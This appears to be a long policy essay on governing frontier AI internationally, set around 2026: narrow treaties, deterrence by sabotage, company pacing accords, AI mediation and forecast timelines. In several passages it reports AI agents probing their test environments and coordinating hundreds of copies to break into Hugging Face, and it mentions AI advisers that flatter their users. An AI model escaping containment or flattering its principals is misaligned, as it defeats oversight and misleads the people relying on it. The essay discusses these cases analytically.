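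American chip controls also affect developers, since they limit the computing power Chinese companies can use. But the United States imposes them unilaterally, so they are a substitute for agreement and may make it harder to reach. They could also lose their effect if China learns to make comparable chips. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

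AI developers made some of the most visible changes of 2026 themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It did so without an international agreement and could decide for itself when to resume.

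## Could fewer parties, or no agreement at all, be enough?

Most countries cannot build frontier AI, so an agreement may not need to include all of them. The United States and China could make a deal between themselves, or one country could stay far enough ahead to set the rules. States could also threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous project. Governments might manage with national laws, or the leading companies might agree to slow down together. All five approaches avoid the long wait for a global treaty, but none deals with every risk.

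### A deal between two powers, or among a few

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explained why states cooperate more easily in small numbers. States often keep agreements because others will retaliate if they don't. Retaliation works only if states can tell who cheated, can punish the cheater without hurting everyone else, and have enough reason to take on that burden. If one of two states cheats, the other knows whom to blame and gains directly from responding. Among 190 states, each may free-ride by leaving the punishment to others.

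The number of parties matters most when a single breach could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each party to an agreement has a 95% chance of keeping it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that everyone keeps it is 90% with two parties, 60% with ten and less than 0.01% with 190. But for now, most of those 190 parties couldn't break a limit on frontier AI, so the agreement would lose little by leaving them out.

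Few states control the advanced chips that frontier AI requires. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines TSMC needs to make them. Governments that control such supplies can restrict sales without the buyers' consent. In 1975, after India's first nuclear test, seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to agree on common restrictions on their sales.

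In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Leicht expects AI agreements to be narrow deals that respond to a particular danger. One of his precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which five powers signed once Britain could no longer afford a naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. Another is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one risk from one country. China and Russia joined it, and Iran mostly complied. Neither agreement lasted. Japan left the naval treaty in 1936, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018.

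An agreement among a few parties would become less useful as AI spread. If the cost of running a model of a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a system that costs $100 million a year to run would cost $100,000 three years later. Many governments and some criminal groups could afford that. They would still need the model's weights, which they could get if the developer published them or somebody stole them.

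The excluded states might also refuse to enforce rules they did not help make. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. A plan that preserves one country's advantage is particularly hard for its rivals to accept. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one study's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance.

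The "Chips for Peace" proposal is meant to make a small group more acceptable to outsiders. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and deny essential inputs such as chips to states that stayed out. Hatz notes that critics think a club of advanced states could still widen the gap between states with the technology and those without it.

However, a deal can start small and grow. Three governments negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and more than a hundred others signed it within about two months. France and China stayed out, and China tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980. The United States and China could also begin alone, but they would need to bring in other states before dangerous systems became cheap, because a single outsider might then cause a catastrophe.

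### Keeping a lead

A country that was far ahead in AI could slow down for safety without losing its lead. It could also make other countries follow its rules in return for access to its chips and models. In November 2025, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. It argued that safety rules would barely affect this lead.

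The arithmetic supports that argument for modest rules. Suppose that every tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, and that smaller advantages count in proportion to their logarithm. Rules that used up 1% of American computing power would then set the United States back two or three days, whatever the size of its lead. The shares of computing power that a speaker gave at the UN suggest only a fivefold advantage, or a lead of roughly 8 to 17 months. A deliberate one-year slowdown would use up most or all of that lead, so the strategy can accommodate careful testing much more easily than a long pause.

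Leicht explains why Washington may see little need for an agreement, though he isn't defending American dominance. Most frontier models come from the United States, which also controls much of the chip supply chain. State or federal institutions could usually change how companies build or use AI if Americans wanted that. Washington might want other countries' help with manufacturing, military bases or export controls, but it doesn't want them to regulate AI more.

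But even a government with little to gain from negotiating may be unable to solve a problem alone. Leicht himself accepts that national measures are unlikely to stop dangerous races or the misuse of openly available models.

The country that is behind may also respond to the leader's restraint by racing harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and how sure the players are that there is a prize. Both may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while its rival sprints to catch up. According to the article, this last situation ends when the rival becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its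 supply of chips falls. That would make evidence about the danger more useful than export controls, though this is a result of the model, not an observation of China.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to slow down and to keep its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against model theft. These positions are consistent because a larger lead allows a longer slowdown, but they may make Chinese cooperation harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

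Better models don't guarantee more power either. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will try to make up for weaker models by putting them into factories, robots and weapons faster. A lead also doesn't protect the leader from its own mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading company in the leading country. The leader might not use its lead to work on safety, and might use it to dominate everyone else. At the signing of an AI accord in September 2026, Trump said there would be "a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A government that takes this view may use a lead to go faster.

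### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

During the Cold War, each superpower knew that it could not destroy the other without being destroyed itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a similar kind of deterrence for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if a state tried to gain control over others by building superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if these failed, bomb its data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

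This approach needs no treaty and little trust. A state that fears permanent domination has a strong reason to act, and a large data centre is an obvious target that depends on power lines and cooling. Hendrycks and his co-authors say states would probably consider sabotage anyway, and want governments to make it more predictable.

It deters a project only if the rival is likely to find the project and stop it in time. Let *G* be what a state gains by finishing a project, *c* the cost of attempting it and *x* the chance that a rival stops it. The state is deterred if

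(1 − *x*) × *G* < *c*.

If *G* is 50 and *c* is 10, *x* must be greater than 80%. A rival that would detect the project in time in 90% of cases, and successfully sabotage it in 80% of those, would stop it only 72% of the time, which is not enough. If the sabotage also destroyed data centres and other assets worth 10, the expected gain from trying would be 40 − 60*x*, and the threshold would fall to 67%. Bombing therefore deters better than quiet disruption, but is much more likely to start a war.

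Detection is the first difficulty, because outsiders can't see what a data centre's chips are doing. A state might also make its decisive advance through better software, without building anything new. Rivals would then have to attack on uncertain evidence or risk acting too late by waiting.

The second problem is escalation. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme before it could produce a bomb. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it went on to pursue a bomb in secret. Today the leading AI powers all have nuclear weapons, so each might doubt that the other would bomb its data centres. If one did, the other would have to decide quickly whether the attack was the start of a larger war. AI accidents would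 add to the danger, because a state that expected sabotage could easily mistake a breach like the one at Hugging Face for an attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend data centres far from cities, more transparency between rivals and clearer warnings about what would trigger sabotage. These measures would help, but they require rivals to communicate and, to some extent, cooperate. Deterrence might therefore give both sides a reason to negotiate limits, as the nuclear stalemate did, but relying on it instead of negotiated limits would be dangerous.

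### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think drastic measures are unnecessary because AI will transform society over decades rather than years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their factories and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI models, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which is usually slowest. If they are right, governments will have time to adapt their laws even if AI can complete much longer tasks each year.

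They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can block the fraud whichever model wrote it. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those few.

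Existing law can address some of the risks. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that developers must correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

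This commercial pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm. In the July 2026 breach, the victim was another company, and the model was not on sale. National law could still have helped. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. All three companies are American, so the United States alone could have required them to isolate their tests properly and report failures promptly.

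The breach can support either side of the argument about whether AI is a normal technology. The agents communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared, a security flaw that competent engineers can fix and regulators can inspect for. But ordinary machines don't search for gaps in their enclosures and organise hundreds of copies to exploit them. One incident is not enough to tell which description will fit more capable systems.

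Resilience is least effective against catastrophes that need to happen only once. If a pathogen has to get past three independent defences that each stop 80% of attempts, 0.8% of attempts succeed. If AI increased the number of attempts tenfold, ten times as many would succeed unless governments added a fourth defence that stopped 90% of those that got past the first three. Better defences are worth having, but a society that expects many more attacks also has reason to prevent some of them at the source, which may be abroad.

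National rules don't remove the incentive to race either. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a race matters less if no country gains a decisive advantage from winning it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast and how powerful AI will become. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very rapid progress. In a November 2025 essay written with its forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems able to do nearly all human cognitive work. Someone who gives this a substantial probability should treat resilience as an addition to cooperation between states, not a replacement for it.

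### What companies can agree among themselves

Companies can act much faster than governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argues that AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors and that developers need more time to make it safe. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Six companies signed an accord with the White House 17 days after the essay was published.

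His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators access like its own employees have, so that the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and going as far as a full pause.

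Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take the first step, but the support was narrower than it looked. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model.

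The second step may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits rivals from agreeing to reduce their industry's output, and a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions, such as a law on joint research, offer only partial protection. But David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and are legal. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks companies should have presented the plan as joint work on safety protocols that would result in slower releases.

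American authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq, this is a useful model for sharing information about AI dangers, but it probably does not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google and needed no waiver for such talks. But talking about safety is easier to defend in court than agreeing to build less. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

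Critics suspect the companies of trying to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive requirements would crush new companies. Even if Amodei is sincere about the danger, his company may profit from the remedy.

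Companies that cooperate for a good purpose can still end up limiting progress toward it. Carmakers worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, for which European regulators fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could agree on a safety standard and stop competing to exceed it. A narrow antitrust exemption, with public supervision and a voice for smaller developers, would carry less of this risk than a broad one.

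Good practices can also spread without any agreement. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then often become interested in the practice. This avoids the antitrust problem. But the blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

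The White House accord of 29 September does not go as far as Amodei's second step. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire external auditors, and put independent board committees in charge of oversight. They did not promise to slow down. The companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

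Outside auditors could discover failures that a company would rather ignore. But the accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

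A developer that ignored the accord could gain time on its rivals and would risk little except embarrassment. No Chinese company signed it. Amodei himself calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. The accord suggests that it may later make sense to write the measures into law.

### Which risks each approach covers

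Governments can combine these approaches, because some cover risks that others don't. For example, American safety law could bind every developer in the United States, and a deal with China could reduce the pressure to race.

| Approach | Risks it could reduce | Risks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deal between the United States and China, or a small group | A race among the members, loss of control in their frontier projects, the spread of advanced chips | Misuse of models that anyone can download or run cheaply, developers in excluded states |
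| One country or alliance keeps a lead | A hostile state reaching the most powerful AI first, pressure on the leader to skip safety tests | The leader's own accidents, a rival racing to catch up, abuse of power by the leader |
| Deterrence by sabotage | An attempt at domination through a large, visible project | Hidden or small projects, accidents, misuse by criminals, war through misjudgement |
| National rules and resilience | Fraud, many cyberattacks, unsafe products, careless testing by domestic developers | Races between states, dangerous foreign systems, catastrophes that need only one success |
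| Coordination among companies | Weak safeguards and poor testing at the companies that take part | Companies that refuse or break their promises, military projects, developers in other countries |

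## Could AI itself make cooperation easier?

Even a small group of states has to reach an agreement and keep it. AI might help them do both, but it could also make lying and surprise attacks easier. So far, experiments with AI mediators have involved citizens and online shoppers rather than rival governments.

### Why states miss deals that both would prefer

Both sides lose something in a war, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that leaves both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would lose 10 in the fighting, win or lose. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. His answer is also relevant to arms races, which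 waste resources that an agreement could save.

One reason is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and may gain by lying about them. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have said the same thing if it had intended to back down, so the Germans learned little from the warning.

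A government may also be unable to reveal the truth safely. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan's spies had given it a much better picture of the forces in the region. If the Russians had known what Japan knew, they might have offered more in negotiations, but Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

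The other reason is that no court can make a state keep its promises. Suppose one state in the territorial dispute will have new weapons next year that raise its chance of winning to 90%. It promises its rival 45 forever, which is more than the 40 the rival expects from fighting now. But next year the rival would expect only 10 − 10 = 0 from a war, so the stronger state could take back nearly everything without a fight. The rival therefore does better by attacking now, although both states would prefer the original deal if someone could enforce it.

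Fearon calls this a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both obstacles, especially the lack of binding promises, create a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds them less convincing as a cause of war because rivals could draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too, since the loser of a lottery might refuse to accept the result.

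### Sharing information without giving away secrets

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, considers how future technology might remove each obstacle. Some failures have simpler causes than the ones Fearon describes, such as leaders misjudging the consequences of their actions or losing their tempers. Assadi suggests that AI assistants could help with these by handling complicated parts of a negotiation.

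To protect secrets, he points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The United States might one day use something like this to show that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, without showing where they are. But while cryptography can prove something about a set of data, it can't prove that the data describe real submarines.

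In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could negotiate through AI delegates. Each government would tell its delegate its secrets, and after negotiating, the delegates would report only the agreed terms and delete everything else. In 1904, such delegates could have compared the Russian and Japanese armies without revealing Japan's plan to the Russians. But a government could still lie to its own delegate, so someone would have to check what the delegates had been told.

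Resolve is even harder to prove than military strength, because it exists only in leaders' minds. Assadi thinks reliable lie detectors would help, but existing ones are not reliable.

AI forecasts might help when governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. In the two-state game, mutual restraint was stable only if both states put the risk of catastrophe above 25%, and a forecast that both trusted might persuade them that the risk was that high. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI forecasters to earn trust by making many predictions that people can check later. However, a good record on elections or wheat prices would be only indirect evidence that they can judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

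### Promises that a machine could enforce

Governments could make their promises more credible by depositing money they would lose if they cheated. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues to do this for environmental treaties, and thinks peace treaties could use the same method. A deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than the gain from cheating. A state that expected permanent dominance from winning an AI race might be willing to lose any sum it could afford to deposit.

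A more speculative idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce an agreement even if one party changed its mind. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design, which is hard because malicious code can look harmless even to experts. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to hide such code in software for nuclear disarmament inspections, which was supposed to compare an object with a real warhead and answer only "yes" or "no".

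The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have dismantled fakes and kept its real weapons. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what their shared program did.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show one another their code and prove that they would keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may reveal little more about their intentions than a brain scan does about a person's. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

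### What experiments on AI mediation have found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on AI mediation, which involved 5,734 people in Britain. The researchers tested a system that Google DeepMind had trained to write statements a group could agree on. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

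Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the best through a simulated election. Members then ranked a few of these statements and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

In 75 other groups, one member acted as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest advantage for the AI.

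Groups also became less divided after deliberating with the AI. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scored 20 points. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when 372 other people only read one another's opinions, so exposure to other views does not explain the change. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests the method may matter more than whether a machine carries it out.

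The AI's revised statements gave minority views a weight of about 36%, more than the 29% of opinions that minorities held on average. In a further test with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied a more hostile setting. They asked 164 people to play an online seller, while an AI played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Each seller had no mediator, an AI mediator, or one of 50 inexperienced human mediators.

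The AI mediators were significantly better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested more trade-offs, such as a refund in return for deleting a bad review. It is less clear that they produced better deals, because their advantage in disputes with more room for a mutually beneficial trade was only marginally significant.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) is even further from diplomacy. It tested an AI that prepares people for mediation, using a conflict between roommates and two samples of 38 and 22 people. The study measured what participants reported immediately afterwards, but not how they then negotiated.

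*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth was important to success in a large competition between AI negotiators. Dominant agents claimed more for themselves when they reached a deal, but they didn't reach significantly more deals or create more value for both sides. So a government that cared mainly about its own share might still tell its agent to be aggressive.

### From citizens to rival governments

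These results are weak evidence on whether AI could help the United States and China agree to limit frontier AI, because the experiments largely left out the obstacles that Fearon describes. The British participants had little reason to hide their real opinions, and endorsing a statement didn't oblige them to do anything. In the jersey dispute, the mediator could see how much each side valued a refund, a review or an apology. A mediator between governments would have to learn each side's priorities from people with good reason to mislead it. The seller also risked only a bonus of up to $3, and the dispute ended once both sides accepted a deal, so nobody had to keep a promise for years.

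Tessler and colleagues say that their system cannot check facts and that it needs participants to contribute in good faith. They also note that people who communicate only through a machine miss the chance to build relationships. This could be a serious loss in diplomacy, because officials who know each other may find it easier to talk during a crisis. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

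The experiments are still relevant to negotiations where both sides want an agreement but can't find wording or a trade that suits them both. AI could draft hundreds of versions of a treaty overnight and look for one that both governments might accept. The governments wouldn't have to trust the AI, because their own lawyers could read the draft. This would be a cheap way to prepare the ready-made treaties that Chatham House recommends.

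### Surprise attacks, deception and persuasion

AI could also destroy agreements that would otherwise hold, by giving states more to gain from striking first. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

In the territorial dispute, each state expected 40 from a war, which left 20 to bargain over. If AI made it possible to disable an enemy's defences without warning, so that whoever attacked first won 65% of the time, each state would expect 65 − 10 = 55 from a surprise attack. Together they would need 110 to prefer peace, but there is only 100 to divide.

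Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. Even in July 1914, when leaders greatly overestimated the value of attacking first, they did not reason this way. A smaller advantage would still make peace more fragile. If the attacker won 55% of the time, each state would need 45, leaving only 10 to bargain over.

AI may also help cheaters as much as inspectors. It could search satellite images and shipping records for signs of a secret project, but it could also help the project finish sooner. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, doubling a secret project's chance of success to 20% raised the share of unfinished projects that inspectors had to detect to deter cheating from a third to 87.5%. If AI caused that doubling, cheating would become worthwhile even if AI also raised the detection rate from 40% to 80%.

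Persuasive AI could help or harm negotiations. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months. Later work suggests that the facts GPT-4 presented mattered more than any special persuasive skill. But a government could use AI to argue convincingly for false claims, such as that a rival had broken a treaty. If leaders responded by distrusting everything they heard, they might also dismiss accurate warnings, as the Germans did in 1914.

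### An adviser built by a rival

An AI mediator is most useful if each side tells it what terms it would really accept, which neither side wants the other to learn. Chinese officials would confide in an American system only if they believed that it sent nothing to Washington and did not favour American interests. China already tends to suspect a trap in American proposals for limits, as Sullivan noted, and would have at least as much reason to suspect an American mediator. Publishing the system's weights would not remove the suspicion, because experts still can't tell from a neural network's weights whether it would favour one side.

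Each government could use its own AI instead, and consider only terms that both systems recommended. Neither would have to trust the other's AI, but each system might exaggerate its government's demands, as human negotiators do. A government's own system may also give it bad advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI advisers could flatter their users by confirming what they already believe.

### Leaving hard problems to later AI

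Some people who expect superintelligent AI think that governments needn't solve most of these problems now. They argue that no treaty on other matters will help if people lose control of such a system, and that people who keep control can ask it to design the treaties. An AI far more capable than any diplomat might find terms that nobody has thought of, or invent inspections that reveal no secrets. On this view, years of negotiation today could be wasted effort, like searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

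Waiting might also make states richer and therefore more willing to compromise. People usually value an extra dollar less the more they have, so a rich country may have less reason to risk what it has to take more. Assadi warns that this is a fact about modern human psychology and could change. A leader who wants power rather than wealth may never feel he has enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, such as those raised by advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. But they argue that others will come before any AI able to solve them. For example, a small group might use less advanced AI to seize a country. More capable AI could not easily undo this later, because the same group would control it. Any agreement between rivals to prevent a reckless race to superintelligence, or to share the gains, must also come before superintelligence does.

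Many delays also have human causes. Politicians serve terms of several years, and officials need time to learn a subject. Rules on procurement and data privacy may stop a government from using the best AI when it needs it most. Leaders could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. Governments took a median of nearly ten years to open talks on the ten agreements compared earlier, then a median of 1.8 years to bring into force the treaties that took effect. Using AI to finish the talks in a single day would not have shortened either period.

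Better AI might shorten those waits too, by showing leaders sooner what they stand to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start testing AI tools for negotiation and forecasting now, so that officials know how far to trust them before an emergency. They also suggest that states could agree to postpone some decisions until AI can help with them. For example, states could temporarily ban probes from settling other star systems, then use superintelligence to work out fair rules. An agreement to slow frontier AI could also give governments more time, but they would have to negotiate it with whatever help they have today.

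## When would governments have to begin?

Governments would have to begin early enough for every part of an agreement to work before AI becomes dangerous. They can estimate the latest safe start by subtracting the lead time of those parts from the date of the danger. Lead time is the time between the decision to build something and the day it works. If the danger arrives in mid-2028, even a two-year plan should have started by mid-2026. If it arrives in 2050, governments have about two decades before they need to open talks.

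### Three forecasts of different things

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he considered the automated coder equally likely to arrive before or after mid-2028.

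The group's preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In August, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and assumed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also assumed that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although it thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029.

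Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, requires much more. The system must pass cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The median forecast was mid-2030 in February 2025 and July 2032 by that August.

The latest date comes from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which counts AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, assuming they did, a median date of 2050. Together, these estimates imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

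AI could become dangerous before or after it reaches these milestones, so a government planning an agreement should ask when the particular harm it wants to prevent becomes possible. An AI that helps people make biological weapons could be dangerous long before it can assemble anything with a robot arm, while an automated coder might do little harm if its developer kept it secure.

### What changed in November 2026

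The Metaculus and expert panel figures predate new evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead.

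*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days later. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in its most aggressive forecast, the AI Futures Project had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%.

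All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers, if it had to use the AI without humans or the humans without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The mid-2028 forecast for the automated coder, a less capable system, is therefore out of date.

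Other well-known researchers have also shortened their estimates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting.

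The METR report is strong evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but much weaker evidence of when AI will replace researchers. It covers one company, and benchmark tests leave out much of what researchers do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Governments should therefore treat the end of 2027 as a serious but uncertain possibility.

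### Counting back from the danger

Suppose an agreement needs 24 months of talks, 18 months of ratification and 18 months to build verification. Let *D* be the date of the danger. If governments take the stages one after another, the latest start is

*D* − (24 + 18 + 18) = *D* − 60 months.

Governments can save 18 months by building the verification system while diplomats negotiate, which leaves 42 months. They can't ratify the text until it is written, so to finish in 24 months they would also need commitments that take effect on signature.

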